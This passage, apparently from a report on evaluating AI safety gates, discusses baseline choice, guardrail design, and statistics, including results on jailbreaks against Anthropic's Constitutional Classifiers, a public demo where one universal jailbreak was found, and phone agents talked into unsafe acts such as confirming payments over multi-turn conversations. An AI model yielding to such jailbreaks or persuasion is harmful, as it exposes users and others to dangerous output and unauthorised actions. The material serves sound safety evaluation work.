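*Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) found a flaw in the comparison with TREC. The best original systems had usually worked from long descriptions of what the user wanted, while many later papers used only short titles. On every collection the study re-examined, more than one later result beat the best title-only system, and on two collections most of the published results did. The claim that search had not improved in a decade was therefore too strong, but the finding that many papers used weak baselines still held.

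The other field uses machine learning to solve the equations that describe fluids. A learned solver is useful if it is faster than standard numerical methods. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 articles that made this comparison, and 76 of them claimed a win for machine learning. They checked each win against two rules: the comparison had to be at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method had to be efficient for that problem.

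| Verdict on the baseline | Articles |
|---|---|
| Weak | 60 (79%) |
| Possibly weak | 2 (3%) |
| Fair | 14 (18%) |

The equal-accuracy rule matters because any standard solver runs faster if the user accepts a rougher answer. Without the rule, switching a solver to coarser settings could look like an improvement of orders of magnitude in speed. The equivalent rule for two gates is to set both to publish the same share of clean reports before comparing their leaks.

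McGreivy and Hakim then reran the comparison for ten articles with a stronger baseline, and the standard method won in seven. In nine of the ten, the stronger baseline was at least a hundred times faster than the article's baseline. They chose mainly highly cited articles on simpler problems, so 70% is not an estimate for the whole field. The 79% comes from their judgement of each article, though they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure. They noticed that articles with fair baselines tended to report smaller gains, which is a reason to check the baseline most carefully when the reported gain is very large.

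For language-model agents, the nearest equivalent is a pilot audit, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026). Moghadasi and Ghaderi began it after finding that two reports using different scaffolds gave scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified. They scored twelve benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully each described the benchmark, the scaffold, the model settings, the cost and the failures. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on ordinary question sets averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models.

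These scores measure disclosure, so a paper could score well and still use a poor baseline. The audit is also small, and one person did all the scoring. But when a paper omits costs, readers can't tell from it whether two agents had matched budgets, which matters directly for evaluating wrappers.

### Do gains over a weak baseline carry over?

A weak baseline would do little harm if a technique that improves a poor system also improved a good one. Kharazmi and colleagues tested this for methods that rearrange search results to cover more meanings of a query. They applied nine versions of these methods to 71 existing systems, which they grouped by how well each performed beforehand. Their percentages correspond to these counts of statistically significant changes:

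| Starting system | Combinations tested | Improved | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (19 systems) | 171 | 81 | 1 |
| Strong (10 systems) | 90 | 4 | 24 |

All four improvements to strong systems came from versions that used lists of meanings based on TREC's own relevance judgements, which is close to using the answer key. When the researchers put the same documents in the best possible order, scores were on average 24% higher than the methods had achieved. Strong systems had room to improve too, so a lack of headroom doesn't explain the failures.

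Gains over weak systems did have some value as evidence, because the methods that improved the most weak systems tended to harm the fewest strong ones. A wrapper that helps many weak models may therefore be unlikely to harm a strong one, but that doesn't mean it will help. The result also comes from search methods rather than safety gates, and it shows only that improvements can fail to carry over.

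### A person and an AI system compared with the better of the two

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion, as in research on people who make decisions with help from AI. This research is relevant to gates that pass doubtful cases to a person. Suppose a doctor is right in 75% of cases, an AI system in 85%, and the doctor using the system in 82%. The doctor using the system is seven percentage points better than the doctor alone but three points worse than the system alone.

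Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, expressing each difference in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. On average, the pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses appeared in decision tasks, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. Pairs tended to do better than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the person, and worse when it was the AI.

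This pattern fits the arithmetic of recovery and damage, with the person acting as the gate. But the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. The AI alone probably now outperforms the person alone more often, but the improvement may also change how people use its advice.

"The better of the two" may not be an option. If the law requires a doctor to decide, the hospital can only choose between the doctor with the system and the doctor without it, so the gain of 0.64 is the relevant figure. The comparison with the better partner matters to someone who could let either work alone. That comparison is also slightly too demanding, because the researcher learns which partner was better only from the results.

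### When a baseline is unfairly strong

Reporting the best of several noisy scores overstates a baseline's performance, just as it overstates a wrapper's. If each score has a standard error of two points, the higher of two equally good baselines will score 1.1 points too high on average, and the best of ten about three points too high. In the invented example at the start of this section, someone who tried ten prompts on the current raw model and reported the best score could erase most of the wrapper's four-point gain without having found a better prompt.

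Armstrong and colleagues anticipated the objection that the best of many TREC systems may owe its place partly to luck, which makes it an unstable baseline. They replied that later researchers had years to improve on it and could study the test collections first, which the original teams could not do. That is a reasonable answer when judging a decade of papers, but it would be a poor reason to reject a single new method that fell just short of the best TREC result.

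Tuning on the test cases is a more serious fault. If someone wrote the one-sentence prompt after reading the raw model's failures, its 87% may fall on new cases, while a wrapper developed on other data would keep its 88%. A baseline can also have resources that the wrapper lacks, as the TREC systems did with their longer queries. McGreivy and Hakim define a fair comparison as one that neither overestimates nor underestimates either method.

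The remedy is to settle the baseline before anyone sees the test results. The hospital could choose the best of ten prompts for the raw model on 100 development reports, then write down the prompt, model version, tools, budget and main comparison before running both arms on new reports. Luck may still influence which prompt wins, but that luck can't inflate the prompt's score on the new reports.

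A baseline fixed in advance can still be weak. All 60 weak comparisons that McGreivy and Hakim found could have followed a plan written beforehand. The plan therefore also needs a rule for strength, such as including the best simple method published for the task or having someone with no stake in the gate tune the raw model. Lin (2018) notes that papers on language processing commonly reproduce a shared table of earlier results, which makes it harder to get a hand-picked comparison past reviewers. For agents, the hospital can use such a table to find candidate baselines to rerun.

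Researchers do not generally agree that the strongest system is always the right comparison. Kharazmi and colleagues cite advice to choose a baseline that is strong, works on the same principles as the new method, fits the same framework and is relevant to the hypothesis. They found little or no research testing any of this advice except the part about strength. Under this advice, the same model without the gate is a more suitable baseline for a gate than a different and better model, although a buyer who could switch to the better model should know how it scores. If such a model comes out after the hospital has fixed its plan, the hospital can add it as an extra arm and report the late addition.

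## Is a wrapper worth keeping if average decisions do not improve?

If a hospital tests a gate against a strong baseline and finds that its agent gets no more reports right with the gate, the hospital may still have good reasons to keep it. The gate may stop a harm so rare that preventing it hardly changes the average, or enforce a limit that the hospital wants whatever the model decides.

### Limits the model cannot override

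*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for such limits on robots that use foundation models (large models trained on broad data) to see, plan or move. In the proposed design, every plan and command passes through a separate guardrail before the robot acts. A decision gate screens plans for problems such as a misread instruction. An action gate then changes or stops any movement that would break a physical limit, such as by causing a collision.

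The main argument for a separate guardrail is that training makes safe behaviour more likely but does not stop the motors from acting on the model's mistakes in unfamiliar situations. Catastrophic failures rarely appear in real-world data, so training covers them least. Engineers can also inspect and update the guardrail without retraining the model.

The opposing view is that developers should build safety into the model, for example by training it on human feedback or written principles. Kim and colleagues accept that this improves typical behaviour, and one of their examples suggests a further advantage. A household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks into its path. A gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and stop the robot with the pan in its grip, while a model that had learned to behave safely might move the pan away. Kim and colleagues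 propose a more flexible gate, which lets the robot continue at a lower speed as long as it stays about a metre from the child.

The paper reports no experiments, and its argument does not fully support the word "necessary". A guardrail trained on data has also had few catastrophes to learn from. The case is strongest for limits written in ordinary code, such as a minimum distance or a list of permitted tools, because engineers can check what the code allows. Mylonas and colleagues tested a control-room layer of this kind, and its rules held in all 1,416 runs. The model also can't bypass a classifier that every action must pass through, but the classifier can misjudge an action.

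A gate can also record what the agent proposed, which rule applied and who approved the action. This record helps investigators after an incident, though it doesn't show how many harms the gate prevented. But a logging program could keep much of the same record without blocking anything, so a hospital that wants a gate mainly for its records should compare it with logging alone.

### Ordinary traffic and deliberate attacks

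Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how a layer can prevent serious harm without benefiting ordinary users. They check prompts and answers for dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse. The table combines results from two Anthropic publications, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, which describes the successor.

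| | No classifiers | First version | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% | |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of traffic |
| Added computation | | 23.7% | about 1% |

Testing on ordinary conversations alone would have shown only drawbacks, which were about 19 more refusals in 5,000 conversations and a quarter more computation. But the first version stopped 95% of the synthetic attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

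The baseline of 86% depends heavily on the choice of attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper behind the first version, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) kept only synthetic attacks that worked on a helpful-only model. They also tried a sample of prompts from people Anthropic paid to attack an earlier prototype. On these, the safety-trained model without classifiers gave a harmful answer only about 14% of the time, probably because the attackers had reworded the questions into milder requests. The prototype reduced this to 0.5%. The relative reduction was therefore about 95% in both tests, but the absolute reduction was 82 percentage points in the first and 13.5 in the second. The two tests also used different grading and model versions.

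The same sample gives some evidence on whether safety belongs in the model. The helpful-only model failed on about 16% of these prompts. Safety training removed about 2 percentage points, and the prototype classifiers removed nearly all the rest. The comparison isn't quite fair to the model, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. But refusing 44% of prompts at random would have left a failure rate of about 8%, so the prototype's refusals were selective. An improved version refused about 1.7% of traffic and had an even lower failure rate on the same sample, though the attackers had not aimed their prompts at it.

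Anthropic describes the successor's refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the successor with a stronger baseline, a rebuilt version of the older design. The rebuilt version refused 0.073% of traffic and the successor 0.050%, a drop of about a third. The saving in computation is much clearer, since the successor needed 3.5% as much as the rebuilt version.

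There is weaker evidence that the successor is harder to break. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the successor and 13 in 695,000 on the rebuilt system. If the two were equally vulnerable, a difference at least this large in the successor's favour would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The two systems also protected different models.

The successor's first stage reads the protected model's internal activations. Kim and colleagues advise against relying on these because the guardrail might inherit the model's blind spots. Yet Cunningham and colleagues found that two separate classifiers' predictions overlapped more with each other than the first stage's predictions did with a separate classifier's. Separate models may still have similar blind spots, so an evaluator should measure whether two checks miss the same cases.

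### One request or a whole conversation

The length of the test conversation can also change the result. *Alignment Is Local* (An, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a phone screen for a user who tries to persuade them to do something unsafe, such as confirming a payment without the owner's consent. The guardrail was a one-line safety instruction, so it could advise the agent but not block anything. For each of 43 harmful aims, the agent received four separate requests and two four-turn conversations. The table shows how often the user succeeded.

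| Model | One request: raw / guarded | Reduction (points) | Four turns: raw / guarded | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 76.7% / 37.2% | 39.5 | 79.1% / 58.1% | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.7% / 23.8% | 9.9 | 53.5% / 44.2% | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1% / 14.5% | 25.6 | 62.8% / 34.9% | 27.9 |

When the conversation lasted four turns, the success rate with the guardrail rose by 20 to 21 points on every model. The rate without the guardrail rose by about as much for Claude and GPT, so the guardrail still lowered the rate on those two models by about as many points as before. The reduction in points shrank substantially only on Qwen, as An and colleagues acknowledge. As a share of the failures without the guardrail, though, the reduction shrank on every model: from 51% to 27% for Qwen, from 29% to 17% for Claude and from 64% to 44% for GPT.

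They also note that guarded Claude failed more often over four turns (44.2%) than raw Claude did on single requests (33.7%), and infer that the longer conversation cancels out the guardrail. The right baseline for a four-turn conversation is the raw agent over four turns, which failed 53.5% of the time. Part of the increase from single requests to four turns may come from having four chances to fail. If guarded GPT failed independently on 14.5% of requests, 47% of four-request conversations would include a failure, more than the 34.9% observed.

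The guardrail was less effective against requests that hid their harmful purpose. On each of the three models, it lowered their success rate by 7 or 8 points less than it did for explicit requests. Each difference could be due to chance, but all three are in the same direction.

### Why a run without failures is weak evidence

With the guardrail on, Qwen and Claude refused none of the 23 harmless scenarios. This is limited evidence that they rarely refuse harmless requests, because an agent that refused 12% of such scenarios would still have a 5% chance of refusing none of the 23.

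In general, if an agent fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when nobody has seen a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for samples of more than 30. If the hospital's gated agent completes 300 runs without a leak, its true leak rate could still be 1%.

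A raw agent that leaks once in 1,000 runs would also complete 300 runs without a leak 74% of the time. The clean record therefore doesn't show that the gate worked, and a clean record without the gate wouldn't show that the hospital doesn't need it. Ruling out a leak rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. Showing that a gate cuts the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000 takes about 15,000 runs per arm if the arms use different cases.

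The bound also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harms before trusting a count of zero. A control group is still necessary if some harms would occur even without the intervention. For example, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a painkiller study, planned for 1,250 patients, enough to put the rate of liver problems below 2.4 per 1,000 if none occurred. Because its designers expected a few liver problems, they added a comparison group of similar size.

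Anthropic's tests show how quickly a count of zero can change. In the prototype test, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and found none. If each participant counts as one trial, the upper bound on the success rate is 1.6%. Anthropic then held a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past at least the first question, four got answers to all eight, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. One success among 339 participants is 0.3%, well within the earlier bound. Attackers are also not independent trials, because one person who finds a working method can share it with everyone else.

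The count of zero also depended on the definition of failure. The software developer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak would still have exposed a worrying gap if it worked on only some of the questions. Nine of the 113 reports that participants submitted had answers to more than six of the ten questions, if an answer counts when it has at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer. When Sharma, Tong and colleagues required about as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report had answers to more than five.

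### When one harm outweighs many false alarms

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is unsafe, and a gate catches 80% of unsafe actions and blocks 0.5% of safe ones. In a million actions, it stops 800 unsafe ones and 4,995 safe ones. If stopping an unsafe action counts as a correct decision, the share of correct decisions falls from 99.90% to 99.48%, even though the gate prevents four-fifths of the harm.

The gate is worth keeping if 800 harms are worse than 4,995 blocked safe actions, so one harm must be more than about six times as bad as one blocked safe action. A leak of patients' names would easily meet this condition if a blocked safe action only delays a report by an hour. This calculation applies the headroom formula to single actions, with harms and blocked safe actions weighted differently.

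Doctors face the same trade-off when deciding whether a test should trigger treatment. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a way to evaluate such tests by their consequences instead of their accuracy alone. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w.

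Sensitivity is the share of unsafe actions the gate catches, specificity is the share of safe actions it allows, and prevalence is the share of all actions that are unsafe. The weight w is the harm of one false alarm divided by the benefit of one correct alarm, a ratio that *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives from the choice between treating a patient and not treating. With the figures above, net benefit is 0.0008 − 0.004995w, which is positive if w is below about 0.16.

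Decision curve analysis also compares a test with treating everyone and treating no one, which here correspond to blocking every action and having no gate. Blocking everything has a net benefit of 0.001 − 0.999w, and it beats the gate only if one harm is worse than about 4,970 blocked safe actions. In that case, the hospital shouldn't let the agent take such actions at all. If one harm is as bad as between 6 and 4,970 blocked safe actions, the gate is the best of the three choices.

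The result depends heavily on the raw model's failure rate. If only 1 action in 10,000 is unsafe, the wrapper is worth keeping only if a harm is more than about 62 times as bad as blocking a safe action. The hospital may have trouble telling these two cases apart, because even 3,000 runs without a failure would only rule out rates above 1 in 1,000. The 80% should also count only harms that would otherwise have happened. If the raw agent would have corrected a quarter of the caught actions itself, the earlier threshold of about six rises to about eight.

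Computation and delay can matter more than either correction, because the gate checks every action. If the computation and delay from one check are a hundredth as bad as blocking a safe action, the threshold triples to about 19.

### A different claim needs a different test

These arguments can justify keeping a gate, but they do not show that it improves decisions. Suppose a vendor promised more correct reports, the hospital's trial found no gain, and the vendor now says the gate's real purpose is to stop rare leaks. That may be true, but the trial did not test it. The hospital would need to run both arms on cases with planted leaks, and separately measure how often the gate blocks safe reports in ordinary work. If the vendor instead claims that the agent can't publish without approval, the hospital should test this by trying to make the agent do so.

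The trial found no significant difference, so its data are compatible with no effect. They may also be compatible with a considerable loss, so the vendor can't use this result to show that the gate does no harm. To show that two arms are equivalent, the hospital must state in advance the largest difference it would accept, called the margin, and then show that the true difference probably lies within it. The usual test requires the whole 90% interval to lie inside the margin. Chen and colleagues used this method with a margin of 5 points for completed requests.

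These invented trials both use a margin of 2 points:

| Reports in each arm | Gained / lost with the gate | Net change (points) | 90% interval | Significant difference at 5%? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 / 14 | −1.0 | −3.0 to +1.0 | No | Not shown |
| 4,000 | 100 / 140 | −1.0 | −1.6 to −0.4 | Yes | Yes |

The smaller trial finds no statistically significant difference but can't rule out a loss of 3 points. The larger trial finds a statistically significant loss but shows it is small enough to accept.

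Anthropic's statement that the first classifiers did not significantly increase refusals needs the same care. Its error bars are those for separate samples, although the guarded and unguarded arms used the same 5,000 conversations. The classifiers can only add refusals. If they caused all 19 extra refusals, the increase would be highly significant in a paired test, with a 90% interval of about 0.25 to 0.56 percentage points. That would be enough to show that the increase is below one point, but not quite enough to show that it is below half a point, the limit Sharma, Tong and colleagues had set for added refusals on one of their tuning datasets.

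The hospital can derive its margin from how many held-back reports it considers as bad as one leak. If that number is 50, and the gate prevents 0.8 leaks per 1,000 reports, the gate stops being worthwhile once it holds back 40 safe reports per 1,000. The margin for lost reports should therefore be at most four percentage points, and lower once the hospital counts computation and delay.
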